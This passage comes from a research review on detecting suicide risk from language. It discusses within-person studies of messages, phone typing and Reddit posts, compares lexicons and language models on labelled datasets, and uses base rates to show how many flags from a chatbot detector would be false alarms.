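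The comparison with periods of suicidal thoughts is the most valuable part of this design, since many markers can distinguish a very bad fortnight from a good one. The main weaknesses are the small sample, the number of features tested, and the reliance on participants' memory for dates. If someone misremembers the date of an attempt by a week, messages sent after it could be counted as messages sent before it. All the participants survived, and their messages may differ from those of people who died.

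Ladis, Seitov and colleagues (2024), in *Perceived Burdensomeness and Thwarted Belongingness in Text Messages of Suicide Attempt Survivors*, applied a similar design to the two beliefs central to the interpersonal theory of suicide. Twenty-six people who had survived an attempt supplied their messages and dated the same kinds of period. Messages about being a burden or not belonging were more common in the two weeks before an attempt than at other times. However, the difference from periods of suicidal thoughts without an attempt was no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. This is roughly what the theory would predict, because it links these beliefs to the desire for suicide and not to the capability for it. Two of the researchers, Barnes and Teachman, also worked on the earlier text-message study, so this may not be wholly independent evidence.

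### Five adolescents during a phone study

Researchers rely much less on memory when they are already recording someone's language at the time of the crisis. *In their own words* (Treves, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) drew on a study of 223 high-risk adolescents whose phones recorded everything they typed, in any app, for six months. Five of them went into hospital for a suicidal crisis and had text on record from the 30 days before. Four of the five had attempted suicide the day before admission, and the fifth had active suicidal ideation. The researchers took the admission dates from interviews about health service use and checked them against the typed text.

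The five participants typed an average of about 21,000 entries each, with individual totals from 3,005 to 40,077. An entry was typically a message, a search or a note, and averaged only about four to seven words. That is far too short for word percentages, so Treves and colleagues calculated what share of each day's entries were suicide-related and what share were negative. They identified suicide-related entries with a lexicon made for young people that covers words, slang and emojis, and negative entries with a language model trained to recognise sentiment. They then compared the last ten days before admission with the preceding 20 days and with each person's average for the whole study.

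In four of the five adolescents, both suicide-related language and negative sentiment rose above the person's own average in the ten days before admission. The exception was Case 4, although the paper's discussion reports a rise in suicide-related language in all five. Negative sentiment was highest between five and ten days before admission, while suicide-related language rose most in the last five days. The relative rise was also much larger for suicide-related language, partly because it was so rare to begin with. Negative entries were more than 25 times as common, so even a large increase in their number was proportionally modest.

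Five people are too few to establish that mood worsens before suicidal thoughts appear, as these patterns might suggest, and Treves and colleagues judged the patterns from graphs, without statistical tests. Four of the five made their attempts on the day before admission, so a rise in suicide-related language before admission did not necessarily come before the attempt. The study's most striking figure, an 11-fold rise in such language in Case 3, comes from that same day, and the researchers say that some of this person's language may have been a request for help after the attempt.

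Suicide-related language and negative sentiment also sometimes rose during the 20 comparison days, when no admission was near. The lexicon could not separate intent from jokes or exaggeration, and the two clinicians who read the entries from the last ten days found both distress and remarks that seemed meant to shock friends. The study also contains no analysis of the many participants who had no crisis during those six months. Some of them probably had ten-day stretches that looked just as bad, and without a count of those stretches, nobody can say how many false alarms these signals would produce.

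The peaks that the programs found in suicide-related language often fell on days when the clinicians had noted suicidal thoughts or an attempt, but rises in negative sentiment did not match the days the clinicians had marked as important. An automatic topic analysis also largely missed the conflicts with family and friends that the clinicians found in several cases. One reason is that the software treated each entry separately. If someone types "I went to school" and then "I hated it", the first entry is neutral and the second has no topic. In Case 4, a friend's suicidal behaviour seemed to have affected the participant, but the lexicon missed this because the relevant entries contained no explicit suicidal language.

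No topic became more frequent in all five people's entries. Entries about school and death became more frequent in Case 2, and entries about treatment in Case 4. This is an obstacle for a general-purpose detector, because the most informative change for one person may be irrelevant for another.

Still, the recording worked well. Typed text was available on 96% of the days before admission, while answers to regular surveys were available on only 33%. People in a crisis may stop filling in questionnaires but keep texting their friends.

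Larger phone studies have mostly tracked suicidal thoughts rather than crises. *Smartphone-based text obtained via passive sensing* (2025) followed 79 people for 28 days, took regular screenshots of their phones and counted risk-related words in them. These counts were associated with the suicidal thoughts and plans participants reported during the same weeks. The analysis also separated differences between people from changes within a person, which this field needs. But a screenshot captures whatever is on the screen, so the words may come from a friend's message or a news article.

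Few studies so far have followed the same person up to a crisis. *Conceptualization From the Sensors to Suicide-Related Outcomes* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed research up to the end of 2025 that looked for links between automatically collected phone or wearable data and suicidal thoughts or behaviour. Only three of the 14 studies it found used language, and two of those found a link.

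### The weeks around a post

Social media offers more people and longer histories, but the event is less certain. The Reddit study by Entwistle and colleagues compared people with each other, as described above, and also followed users over time. The event was a post disclosing suicidal thoughts on the day of writing, suicidal behaviour within the same week, or recent self-injury. Most suicide-related disclosures were about thoughts and feelings, and few were about an attempt.

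Entwistle and colleagues averaged each user's language for each of the three weeks before the disclosure and the three weeks after it, leaving out the day itself. They required posts in at least two of the three weeks on each side, which left 159 suicide-related disclosures by 124 users and 43 self-injury disclosures by 40 users. They then fitted a mixed model, a regression that allows each user a different usual level and estimates how far the group departs from it each week, with the earliest week as the baseline.

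Before the suicide-related disclosures, several kinds of word changed at different times:

- Anxiety words rose between the third and the second week before the post, and stayed high in the final week.
- Sadness words and swear words rose in the final week.
- "He" and "she" words fell in the final week and stayed lower for the three weeks after.

Entwistle and colleagues interpret the drop in "he" and "she" as a withdrawal of attention from other people, which would fit the theories about isolation. The drop could also come from a change of subject. People on a forum for borderline personality disorder often write about a partner or an ex, and someone who starts writing about their own despair instead will use "he" less often, even if the relationship matters to them as much as before.

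The study found no significant change in several other markers: "I" words, negations, absolutist words, anger words, and the broad categories of positive and negative emotion. When the same study compared different people, "I" words and absolutist words had some bearing on who was at risk, but it did not detect a link between these words and when a person was at risk.

The pattern for self-injury was different. Sadness words rose two weeks before the disclosure, then fell sharply in the final week, which Entwistle and colleagues tentatively interpret as emotional numbness. Words about connection with others, such as "together", became rarer two weeks before the disclosure, and anger words increased only after it. With 43 cases, these results need repeating before anyone builds on them, but they are a reason not to assume that suicidal thoughts and self-injury share the same warning signs.

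The researchers tested 16 word categories for two kinds of event and did not correct for the number of tests. Ten of the 32 tests were significant, where chance alone would produce one or two. Word use probably did change, though any single result might be due to chance.

Changes in the weeks after a suicide-related disclosure are hard to interpret. Swearing fell back in the first week, then rose in the second by more than it had risen before the disclosure. Anxiety words rose again in the third week. Some users disclosed suicidal thoughts or behaviour more than once within six weeks, and the researchers dropped the overlapping posts from their list of events. The later rises may therefore partly reflect further crises. They may also be ordinary variation, in which case a system that flagged increases in swearing would often raise false alarms.

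*Exploratory Analysis of Social Media Prior to a Suicide Attempt* (Coppersmith, Ngo and colleagues, 2016) studied Twitter users who had publicly mentioned a suicide attempt. Annotators read the tweets to decide whether each statement seemed genuine and when the attempt had happened. Of 554 such users, 163 gave an exact date, and 125 of those had tweeted before that date. No one verified the attempts independently. Most of the users were women aged 15 to 29. The researchers matched each user with a comparison user of the same estimated gender and a similar estimated age.

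A classifier then labelled the emotion in each tweet from three months before the attempt to three months after. Tweets expressing sadness became markedly more common a few weeks before the attempt. Anger was also higher than in the comparison group during the months before, and it rose along with sadness in the week that began on the day of the attempt. Because that week includes the days after the attempt, the rise in anger may be a reaction to it rather than a warning sign. Afterwards both emotions fell to levels closer to those of the comparison group. The classifier mislabelled many individual tweets, as people do, so only the large shifts deserve much weight.

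Before their attempts, these users also used more self-focused language than the comparison group. Entwistle and colleagues list this study among those in which self-focus preceded suicidality. The self-focused language did come first, but a difference between two groups does not show that self-focus rose over time. The users who attempted suicide may have written that way for years, as the poets in the earlier study did.

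### Forecasts from earlier posts

The same distinction applies to research on forecasting suicidal posts. A model can predict who will later write about suicide without detecting any change in that person's language. It only has to find something in the earlier posts that distinguishes future cases from other people, such as a stable habit, a diagnosis or a favourite topic.

In *Discovering Shifts to Suicidal Ideation from Mental Health Content in Social Media*, De Choudhury, Kiciman and colleagues (2016) tried to infer which people would move from general discussion of mental health to suicidal ideation. They treated a first post on Reddit's suicide support forum as the sign of this shift, and compared people who made one with users of the mental health forums who did not go on to post there. According to Entwistle and colleagues' summary, future use of the suicide forum was associated with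 more self-focus, more absolutist language, less socially oriented language, less engagement with the community, and fewer replies and upvotes.

This is a fairly demanding comparison because both groups were already discussing their mental health. It also considers how other people respond, which word counts leave out. It is hard to tell from records alone whether a lack of replies makes people feel worse, or whether people who already feel worse write posts that attract fewer replies. Moving to a suicide forum is a change in where someone posts, and some of these users may have had suicidal thoughts all along and only later found a place to discuss them.

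Shimgekar, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Early and Implicit Suicidal Ideation via Longitudinal and Information Environment Signals*, applied a language model to the same forecasting problem. They compared 500 Reddit users who had posted on the suicide forum, using only what each had written before their first post there, with 500 users who had never taken part in any mental health forum. Two psychologists read the histories of 150 users in the first group up to that first post. They found no explicit suicidal content in 87% of the histories and only vague distress in the rest.

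The model classified 84% of users correctly from their own posts. Adding posts by the ten most prominent people in the user's network of commenters raised this to 90%. Adding the user's own comments and the replies they received made the results worse. The model reached 83% from the other people's posts alone, which changes in the user's own language can't explain.

The choice of comparison group probably explains much of it. Among users who later posted on the suicide forum, 24% of the content in their contacts' posts concerned mental health and life struggles, compared with 12% for the comparison group. People who spend time around mental health discussions have contacts who write about mental health, and the researchers had excluded all such people from the comparison group. The model may therefore have learned to recognise the kind of people a user interacts with online. The warning period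 was also short, as users made their first suicide forum post an average of less than a day and a half after their last post elsewhere. And because the archive covers only April 2019, a user's first post in it may not have been their first ever.

Blum, Liscio and colleagues (2025), in *Reading Between the Signs*, set a harder and more realistic test. They studied the public forum of De Kindertelefoon, a Dutch helpline for young people, where 12- to 18-year-olds write about their problems. They trained a classifier on posts they had labelled by hand, then used it to search the whole forum for posts expressing suicidal thoughts or behaviour. They found 284 users who wrote such a post after at least one earlier post or reply, and 7,256 users who wrote no such post. They then tested whether a second model could distinguish the two groups using only the earlier material. Both groups came from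 the same forum and appeared in their natural proportions, with under 4% of users in the first group.

This model found 71% of the users who went on to write a suicidal post, but only 10% of the users it flagged did so. These figures imply that it flagged about 2,000 of the 7,540 users, roughly 200 of them correctly. The 10% rate among flagged users compares with about 4% among all users. That difference might help a moderator decide which threads to read first, but it would be a poor reason to contact a teenager's parents.

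Blum and colleagues also calculated which earlier post or reply contributed most to each prediction. For most users it came within ten days of the suicidal post, and for 23% within a single day. Half of the users had written three times or fewer, however, so the most informative item often had little chance of being an old one. The timing is therefore weak evidence that the signal builds up just before a disclosure. Titles and tags also contributed much to the predictions, which suggests that the model relied heavily on what the young people were discussing (self-harm, say, or trouble at school) and less on subtle changes in style.

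In both 2025 forecasts, the predicted event is a post, so a young person who has suicidal thoughts but never mentions them online counts as a non-case. So does one who attempts suicide without writing about it.

### Which markers move, and how fast

Only some of these studies can show change within a person. Their results for self-reference and for emotional wording are as follows.

| Study | Event and how researchers dated it | Self-reference before the event | Emotional wording before the event |
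|---|---|---|---|
| van Emmerik and Hamaker | Death of one painter, from historical records | Rose over 29 months | Not measured |
| Glenn and colleagues | Attempts, from survivors' memories | Mixed results | Anger rose and positive emotion fell over two weeks |
| Treves and colleagues | Hospital admissions, from interviews and typed text | Not measured separately from negative sentiment | Negative entries rose over about ten days in four of five people |
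| Entwistle and colleagues | Forum disclosures, mostly of suicidal thoughts | No change | Anxiety rose two weeks before, sadness and swearing in the last week |
| Coppersmith and colleagues | Attempts, from users' own tweets | Higher than in other people, no trend reported | Sadness rose a few weeks before |

Emotional wording changed more consistently. In all four studies that measured it, some form of negative emotion increased or positive emotion decreased, usually within the last few weeks. But the specific emotion varied. Anger rose in the text messages before attempts, whereas sadness and anxiety rose before the forum disclosures and anger did not change. This may be because most of the disclosures concerned thoughts rather than attempts. Among people who already have suicidal thoughts, conditions involving agitation or poor impulse control predict attempts better than depression does,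 so anger might increase mainly when someone is close to acting. Alternatively, people may be angrier in private messages to those they quarrel with than on a support forum. A study that collected both kinds of text from the same people could distinguish between these explanations.

The only clear rise in self-reference within a person comes from van Gogh, with support from Pavese's diary. In the phone study, negative entries containing first-person pronouns increased in three of the five adolescents, but negative entries as a whole had also become more common. The number containing "I" would therefore have risen even if their share of negative entries had stayed the same. The largest direct test, with 159 disclosures, found no change.

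These results may not contradict each other. Self-reference could rise slowly over months or years of isolation and illness and still be flat over the three weeks that Entwistle and colleagues studied. It could also have little room to rise on a support forum, where people write about themselves all the time. The evidence does not support the popular idea that a sudden increase in "I" and "me" signals a crisis. The evidence for absolutist words as a short-term signal is even weaker, since the study that tracked them week by week found no change.

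Even if self-reference did rise in the days before a crisis, it would be difficult to measure in one person. If "I" words normally make up 8% of someone's words, the rate measured in a sample of *n* words has a standard deviation of about √(0.08 × 0.92 ÷ *n*) from chance alone, or 0.86 percentage points for 1,000 words. For a rise from 8% to 9% to be twice the uncertainty in the difference, each period would need about 6,000 words, and the test would still miss roughly half of all rises of that size. Real writing would require more, because "I" words cluster by topic. In the month before admission, four of the adolescents in the phone study typed roughly 400 to 950 words a day. At that rate, collecting 6,000 words takes one to two weeks, and the crisis may have passed by then.

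Suicidal thoughts can change much faster than that. Kim and colleagues cite research in which episodes of heightened suicidal ideation often lasted only one to three hours on average. A weekly or even daily average mixes such a short episode with the ordinary hours around it. A chatbot may receive messages during the episode, but if it keeps no record of earlier conversations, it can't compare them with what the same person wrote before.

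## Recognising suicidal messages: studies of labelled text

A chatbot with no record of a user's earlier conversations can still classify the current message. To test how well a system does this, researchers ask people to label a set of texts, run the system on the same texts and count how often its labels match theirs. They usually report precision and recall, often combined as F1, which is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and is low whenever precision or recall is low.

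The labels are readers' judgements. For *Large language model performance versus human expert ratings*, Thomas, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) asked four counsellors to read the chat histories of krisenchat users and note which of 16 risk factors were present. A factor counted as present only if at least three counsellors saw it. A weighted total of these factors placed each user at one of four risk levels. The researchers picked 100 of 439 chats, 25 from each level, although real users are not spread so evenly. A system that matched these labels perfectly would assess a chat as well as the four counsellors together, but the labels do not record what any user did afterwards.

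### What adolescents type on their phones

Most research of this kind uses public posts, but *Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents* (Bloom, Treves and colleagues, 2026) used private typing. Its data came from the phone study that included the five adolescents admitted to hospital, and from a second study of adolescents with current or past depression and healthy volunteers. The main test used all 171,468 entries from 22 participants, half of whom were the members of the second study who had reported the most severe suicidal thoughts at the start. Trained staff labelled the entries. Two people read each one, and a third settled disagreements.

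The staff counted an entry as suicide-related if it referred to suicide in any way, including jokes, film references and worries about a friend. The test therefore measured recognition of suicidal content, the easiest of the three tasks. Even with this broad definition, and in a group chosen for its high risk, only 749 entries (0.44%) qualified.

Bloom and colleagues built a lexicon for this purpose by combining word lists from earlier studies, adding young people's slang and adjusting the result on 12,000 other entries. To reduce false alarms, they replaced some ambiguous words with longer phrases and counted others only alongside a second word. They compared the lexicon with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, now well behind current ones. They gave the model short instructions and eight labelled examples.

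The new lexicon and GPT-4o mini both had a recall of 0.86, so each caught about 644 of the 749 entries. The lexicon's precision was 0.57 and the model's was 0.36, which means the lexicon flagged about 1,130 entries in total and the model about 1,790. Both did better than two older lexicons not designed for adolescents. The comparison favoured the new lexicon, because the researchers had tuned it on the same kind of text but had not adapted the model. The result is good evidence that a carefully adapted word list can beat a small general model, but little evidence of how a current model would perform.

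The lexicon performed worse on entries from 30 younger children, aged 8 to 16, in a third study. Its F1 fell from 0.68 to 0.40, probably because a much smaller share of the entries were suicide-related (34 of 54,221, or 0.06%). Bloom and colleagues call these children lower-risk, but 14 of the 30 had a history of active suicidal thoughts or attempts. In an ordinary school class, suicide-related entries would probably be rarer still and the lexicon's flags less reliable.

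### Jokes, worries about friends and real disclosures

Bloom and colleagues then ran the lexicon on more than six million entries from the two adolescent studies. Staff read all 8,247 entries flagged in one of the studies, found that 53% were suicide-related, and coded what those entries expressed. On average across participants, 20.2% of the suicide-related entries were jokes or hyperbole, and only 14.5% expressed authentic, current, first-person active ideation or behaviour. These figures suggest that about one in thirteen flagged entries was a disclosure of that kind.

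The 14.5% excludes passive ideation, which might also worry a parent and appeared in 11% of the suicide-related entries. "Authentic" means only that the staff did not take the entry for a joke or an exaggeration. They made no clinical assessment, and they could not work out the meaning or intent of about 5% of entries.

The remaining entries varied widely. Some adolescents reassured a friend that they were safe, some reported that a bully had told them to kill themselves, and others looked for a helpline or discussed a celebrity's death. Giving the same chatbot response to all of these would often be inappropriate. Someone who asks how to support a suicidal friend needs advice on doing that, and may give up if the chatbot keeps asking about their own safety.

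Adolescents with a history of suicidal thoughts or behaviour used a little more of the flagged language. The odds that the lexicon would flag an entry were 1.33 times as high for them in one study and 1.35 times as high in the other. If it flagged 3 in every 1,000 entries by adolescents without such a history, it would flag about 4 in 1,000 by those with one. That difference is too small to tell the two groups apart reliably.

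The difference grew when the researchers counted only what the staff had confirmed:

| Entries counted | Odds ratio for adolescents with a suicidal history |
|---|---|
| Everything the lexicon flagged | 1.33 |
| Confirmed as suicide-related | 1.93 |
| Authentic, current, first-person active ideation or behaviour | 3.27 |
| Support for someone else who was suicidal | 3.06 |
| Jokes and hyperbole | 0.98 |

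Jokes were equally common among adolescents with and without a suicidal history, so counting them as signs of risk makes the two groups harder to tell apart. A particular joke may still be serious. Talk about other people's suicidal thoughts was more common among adolescents with a suicidal history, although it is a false alarm if the task is to judge whether the writer is suicidal now. Bloom and colleagues suggest that these adolescents may have more friends who have been suicidal. The estimate for supportive messages is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 1.15 to 8.07. The researchers treated these comparisons as exploratory.

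GPT-4o mini was poor at identifying which lexicon-flagged entries were authentic, current and first-person. Its recall was 0.65 and its precision 0.34, even though the prompt included up to 100 of the same person's entries from the surrounding two hours. Still, counting only the entries that passed both the lexicon and the model raised the odds ratios from about 1.3 to 2.70 and 2.38. Many of the model's mistakes probably average out over thousands of entries, so a filter can be useful for comparing groups and still be too unreliable to act on after a single message.

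### How the making of a dataset shapes the score

Hospital notes, unlike a teenager's messages, are written by clinicians who have met the patient, but labels on them can still leave unclear when suicidal thoughts occurred. *Before the Labels* (Garg, Rao and colleagues, 2026) examined ScAN, a set of labels for 12,759 notes from 697 hospital stays. Of the 897 passages labelled as present suicidal ideation, 27.8% contained historical markers, meaning wording that refers to the past. "Present" in this dataset means that the notes record ideation rather than its absence, so the label can apply to both current thoughts and thoughts from years earlier.

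Someone with a long history of suicidal thoughts may also have them now, so a label can be right even when the text has a historical marker. But a classifier trained on these labels could learn to treat old episodes as current ones. Garg and colleagues predicted this error but did not train a classifier to test for it.

They also found problems with how the dataset handles doubt. A single annotator labelled the notes and marked 2,237 passages about self-harm as "unsure" because the intent was unclear. The system developed alongside ScAN merges these passages with the negatives, so it learns to treat unclear intent as a negative. A physician independently reviewed only 2.6% of the notes. The dataset also covers only hospital stays with a diagnosis code related to suicide or overdose. Garg and colleagues cite an estimate that such codes capture about 3% of suicidal ideation and 19% of attempts,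 so most of the cases a hospital would want to find are missing from the dataset.

Classifiers tend to score much higher on social media datasets, partly because of where the labels come from. In *Ensemble of Domain-Specific Natural Language Processing and Large Language Models*, Kallstenius, Duvernoy and colleagues (2026) sorted 60,889 posts into nine categories, including suicidal ideation, depression and "normal". The labels came from the forum where a post appeared or the condition its writer claimed to have. A classifier that used word frequencies reached 91.9% accuracy and missed 2% of the suicidal ideation posts. GPT-4o mini without further training reached 58.7% accuracy and missed 32.5% of them.

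Those misses are less alarming than they sound, because a suicidal post that the model labelled "depression" would count as a miss. The word-frequency classifier's success is suspicious, because its F1 for personality disorder was 99% and nobody can diagnose a personality disorder nearly that accurately from a single post. The classifier had probably learned the vocabulary and favourite topics of particular forums, a problem that Kallstenius and colleagues warn about. They also could not check whether the same person had written posts in both the training and the test data.

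Suicidal ideation posts made up 16% of the forum test set, about 37 times the 0.44% share of suicide-related entries in the adolescents' typing. If the word-frequency classifier had the same error rates on the adolescents' typing, roughly a third of its flags would be right, compared with about 96% on the forum posts. The actual share would probably be lower, since the classifier would probably make more errors on short private messages.

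How researchers phrase the question can matter as much as which model they choose. Kallstenius and colleagues at first asked a version of GPT-4o mini trained on these posts to answer with a letter instead of a category name, which lowered its measured accuracy by about 14 percentage points.

Nikmehr, Bilbao-Jayo and Almeida (2025), in *Categorizing and assessing aspects of suicidal ideation detection approaches*, cite a meta-analysis of 54 models with an average sensitivity of 0.66 and specificity of 0.87. The meta-analysis pooled models for ideation, attempts and deaths, so the averages don't show how well any model does on one of these outcomes.

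### Newer language models and degrees of severity

Much of the work from 2025 and 2026 asks models to grade severity instead of giving a yes or no. Krishnan, Ahn and Kim (2026), in *Beyond the Flag*, used 516 posts from a Reddit forum for people with suicidal thoughts. A psychiatrist assigned each post to one of four levels:

1. mentions suicide without any sign of personal risk
2. passive ideation or serious distress
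3. active ideation with signs such as planning or urgency
4. a past or imminent attempt, or immediate danger

The main measure was macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each level, which counts rare levels as much as common ones. The table's last column gives the F1 for separating the two higher levels from the two lower ones. The bottom row shows how a hypothetical system that puts every post at level 4 would score, calculated from the share of posts with each label.

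| System | Exact level correct | Macro F1 | F1 for higher against lower levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 59% | 0.56 | 0.84 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 52% | 0.52 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5.5 | 52% | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| Word-frequency classifier | 57% | 0.40 | 0.86 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 49% | 0.40 | 0.86 |
| Every post at level 4 | 41% | 0.15 | 0.79 |

The language models were better than the moderation service and the word-frequency classifier at telling the four levels apart. The moderation service, which OpenAI designed to flag content that breaks its rules, put 69 of the 123 level 3 posts at level 4, and the classifier never assigned a post to level 2. But both did slightly better than the language models at the simpler task of separating higher levels from lower ones. On that task, two of the three language models did about as well as a system that labels every post severe without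 reading it. Such a system would score well because almost two-thirds of the posts belonged to the higher levels.

Passive ideation was the hardest level for every system, with an F1 of at most 0.32. Krishnan and colleagues think the text alone often does not show whether someone has passive suicidal thoughts or is in general distress. This is a serious weakness for a chatbot, since a gentle question at that stage might help the most.

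The scores measure agreement with one psychiatrist, so the models may be better or worse than the scores suggest. The psychiatrist wrote the definitions, labelled all the posts and wrote the instructions for the language models, which were therefore given the marking scheme, while the moderation service was not. However, the psychiatrist wrote the instructions before labelling anything, and two colleagues who relabelled 20 posts never differed by more than one level. Haiku is smaller and cheaper than Fable 5, so its higher score may only mean that it followed this scheme more closely. Two of the three researchers list a company, Wondi AI, among their affiliations. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models.

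Level 4 covers both past and imminent attempts. Someone who describes an attempt from years ago could therefore receive the same label as someone in immediate danger, although they need very different responses.

The models agreed with the labels much more closely on a second set, made up of 405 single sentences that clinicians had written for the test. Asking Haiku to reason before answering raised its accuracy on these sentences from 72% to 77% but lowered it on the Reddit posts from 59% to 45%. Results from short, clear, invented sentences are therefore a poor guide to how a model will handle a long, muddled message from someone in distress.

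### Group chats and changes over time

A chat message is harder to interpret on its own than a post is. In *SuiChat-CN*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested more than 40 language models on 13,312 passages from public Chinese group chats about suicide. The passages contained, on average, 19 messages from four or five people, and the models had to assign one member's risk to one of six categories. Given a few examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached a macro F1 of 0.76 and GPT-5 0.72.

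Removing the surrounding messages lowered both scores by about three points, a modest loss for context that Wang and colleagues call essential. When the researchers hid every suicide-related word but kept the rest of the conversation, the scores fell by only about two points, so these models do not depend on keywords. This test may have been easy, though, because the rest of a conversation in a group about suicide is likely to be about suicide too.

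Of the high-risk passages, 37.6% contained only indirect signals, such as slang and euphemisms. A list of explicit terms would miss all of these. But the researchers found their passages by searching for a long list of direct and indirect signal words, so the test cannot measure how often a model would miss someone who used none of them. That search is why high-risk passages made up 47% of the data. The researchers also excluded the cases that would be hardest for a working system. They discarded passages on which their annotators could not agree and, in a separate labelling exercise with 17 language models, the 36% of conversations on which the models did not reach a consensus.

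The CLPsych workshop on computational linguistics and clinical psychology runs shared tasks, in which teams test their systems on the same data. Chim, Tsakalidis and colleagues (2024) gave teams a Reddit user's risk level and asked them to find the phrases that supported it. The tasks have since moved from suicide risk to general mental state. *Overview of the CLPsych 2025 Shared Task* (Tseriotou, Chim and colleagues, 2025) reports that 14 teams looked for phrases that showed helpful or harmful states of mind and rated each writer's well-being. The best recall for the phrases was 0.64, on a measure that gives partial credit for similar wording. For sorting posts into three bands of well-being, the best macro F1 was 0.39, compared with 0.13 for always giving the most common score. The test set had only 94 posts from ten people, so small differences between teams' scores mean little.

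Most teams were better at identifying harmful states than helpful ones. If that also holds for chatbots, a model could detect a person's despair but miss a mention of a sister coming to stay, which a counsellor would want to build on.

The 2026 round is closer to the aim of the studies of individuals before a crisis. Teams had to detect moments of change in a person's posts, either sudden switches or gradual escalations (Ali, Tseriotou and colleagues, 2026, *Overview of the CLPsych 2026 Shared Task*). The results table in *psytechlab at CLPsych 2026* (2026) gives the best macro F1 as 0.60 for this task and 0.44 for identifying the detailed elements of a state of mind. Ziaei Bideh, Job and colleagues (2026, *CUNY at CLPsych 2026*) achieved the 0.44 score with a majority vote of three language models.

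Another 2026 competition concerns suicide risk directly. *Explainable Suicide Risk Assessment on Social Media with Multi-Task QLoRA* (2026) reports a score of 0.81 for assigning risk levels to Reddit posts and finding the supporting phrases, and 0.69 for identifying risk and protective factors. The competitions use different measures and categories, so these scores cannot show which task is easier. They suggest that systems are still far from perfect agreement with human readers, even on posts people wrote for strangers to understand.

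### What language models add to word counts

A language model can be useful on a single message, unlike the rate of pronouns or absolutist words, because it can take account of whose suicidal thoughts the message describes, when they occurred and whether the writer is joking. In the phone study, first-person entries about suicide distinguished adolescents with a suicidal history better than suicide-related entries in general did (odds ratios of 3.17 and 1.93). The word "I" is useful here because it identifies whose thoughts the entry describes, regardless of how often the person uses it in other messages.

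Models still have difficulty with irony. *FigSIM* (2026), a dataset of memes about suicide, labels each meme's severity separately from its use of metaphors, puns and irony. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best model at identifying these figures of speech, but Gemini 3 Pro was the best at judging severity, so a model that recognises irony may still misjudge how serious a meme is.

For a coarse split between more and less severe posts, word frequencies still worked as well as the language models Krishnan and colleagues tested. Word lists also need little computing power and can run on a phone without sending private messages to a company. Bloom and colleagues suggest using a lexicon as a first filter, then having a language model or a person review the messages it flags. This review can remove false alarms, but it can't recover the messages the lexicon missed, which were 14% of the suicide-related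 entries in their test.

Neither method can recognise suicidal thoughts that a person doesn't disclose. Bloom and colleagues note that some suicidal episodes may pass without the person typing anything about suicide. Pronouns and absolutist words appear in messages on any subject, but their links with suicidal thoughts are too weak to identify such episodes.

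## Predicting attempts and deaths: accuracy and base rates

Predicting an attempt or a death is much harder than recognising a suicidal message, mainly because very few people attempt suicide in any given week.

### From a flag to a probability

Positive predictive value depends on three numbers: the sensitivity (*Se*), the specificity (*Sp*) and the base rate (*p*).

positive predictive value = (*Se* × *p*) ÷ (*Se* × *p* + (1 − *Sp*) × (1 − *p*))

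*Se* × *p* is the share of all users who are cases and are flagged, and (1 − *Sp*) × (1 − *p*) is the share who are not cases but are flagged.

OpenAI has estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. At that rate, a chatbot with a million weekly users would have 1,500 such users. A detector with 80% sensitivity would flag 1,200 of them. If its specificity were 95%, it would also flag 5% of the other 998,500 users, or about 49,900 people. Only about 2.3% of its flags would be correct.

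Raising the detector's specificity from 95% to 99.9% removes 98% of the false flags, leaving about 1,000, and makes 55% of all flags correct. Raising sensitivity to 100% instead would increase the share of correct flags only from 2.3% to 2.9%.

A specificity of 99.9% per user is also harder to achieve if the detector checks every message, because each harmless message could be falsely flagged. If the specificity were 99.9% per message and errors were independent, about 10% of users who sent 100 harmless messages would get at least one false flag, so the specificity per user would be about 90%.

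The same calculation is often easier with a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often a detector flags true cases than non-cases:

positive likelihood ratio = *Se* ÷ (1 − *Sp*)

Multiplying the odds before the flag by this ratio gives the odds after it. For a probability *p*, the odds are *p* ÷ (1 − *p*). The first detector has a ratio of 0.80 ÷ 0.05 = 16, and the second has a ratio of 800. For rare events, odds and probabilities are almost equal, so multiplying the base rate by the ratio gives a quick estimate of the probability after a flag. For the first detector, this is 0.15% × 16 = 2.4%, close to the exact 2.3%. The shortcut fails when the result is large, as with the second detector, where it would give 0.15% × 800 = 120%.

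### When the target is an attempt

These figures concern what people write in a conversation. For attempts, the Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration (SAMHSA, 2026) reports base rates from a US household survey of more than 60,000 people: 0.9% of adults and 2.9% of adolescents aged 12 to 17 attempted suicide in the past year. If attempts were spread evenly over the year and nobody made more than one, about 170 in a million adults and 560 in a million adolescents would attempt suicide each week.

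For deaths, the table below uses an annual rate of 0.01%, the general population figure given in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025). Sensitivity stays at 80% throughout.

| Target within one week | Cases per million | Correct flags at 95% specificity | Correct flags at 99.9% specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation with signs of planning or intent | 1,500 | 2.3% | 55% |
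| Attempt, adolescents | 560 | 0.9% | 31% |
| Attempt, adults | 170 | 0.3% | 12% |
| Death, general population | 2 | 0.003% | 0.15% |

Even these figures overstate how well a detector would predict attempts, because a detector that finds 80% of suicidal conversations will not find 80% of the people about to attempt suicide. Some of them will not mention suicide to a chatbot, and many people who do mention it will not make an attempt that week. Even if a detector flagged all 1,500 suicidal conversations with no false alarms, and all 170 adults about to attempt suicide had had such a conversation, only about one flag in nine would be followed by an attempt.

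The survey shows a similar gap over a whole year. According to SAMHSA, 13.9 million adults had serious thoughts of suicide and 2.3 million made an attempt, about one for every six with serious thoughts. The other five may also need help, and a flag that is wrong about an attempt can still be right about a person's distress.

### What a weak marker adds

Most language markers are far weaker than the detectors in these examples. In the German chat service, Efe and colleagues found a correlation of 0.11 between "I" words and suicidal thoughts or behaviour. If the groups with and without such concerns are equally large, a correlation *r* corresponds to a difference between their averages of

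*d* = 2*r* ÷ √(1 − *r*²)

standard deviations, which is 0.22 here. Suppose also that the rate of "I" words follows a bell curve in each group, with the same spread. A cut-off that flags the top 5% of non-cases is 1.64 standard deviations above their average, but only 1.42 above the average for cases. About 8% of cases exceed it, so the likelihood ratio is roughly 1.5.

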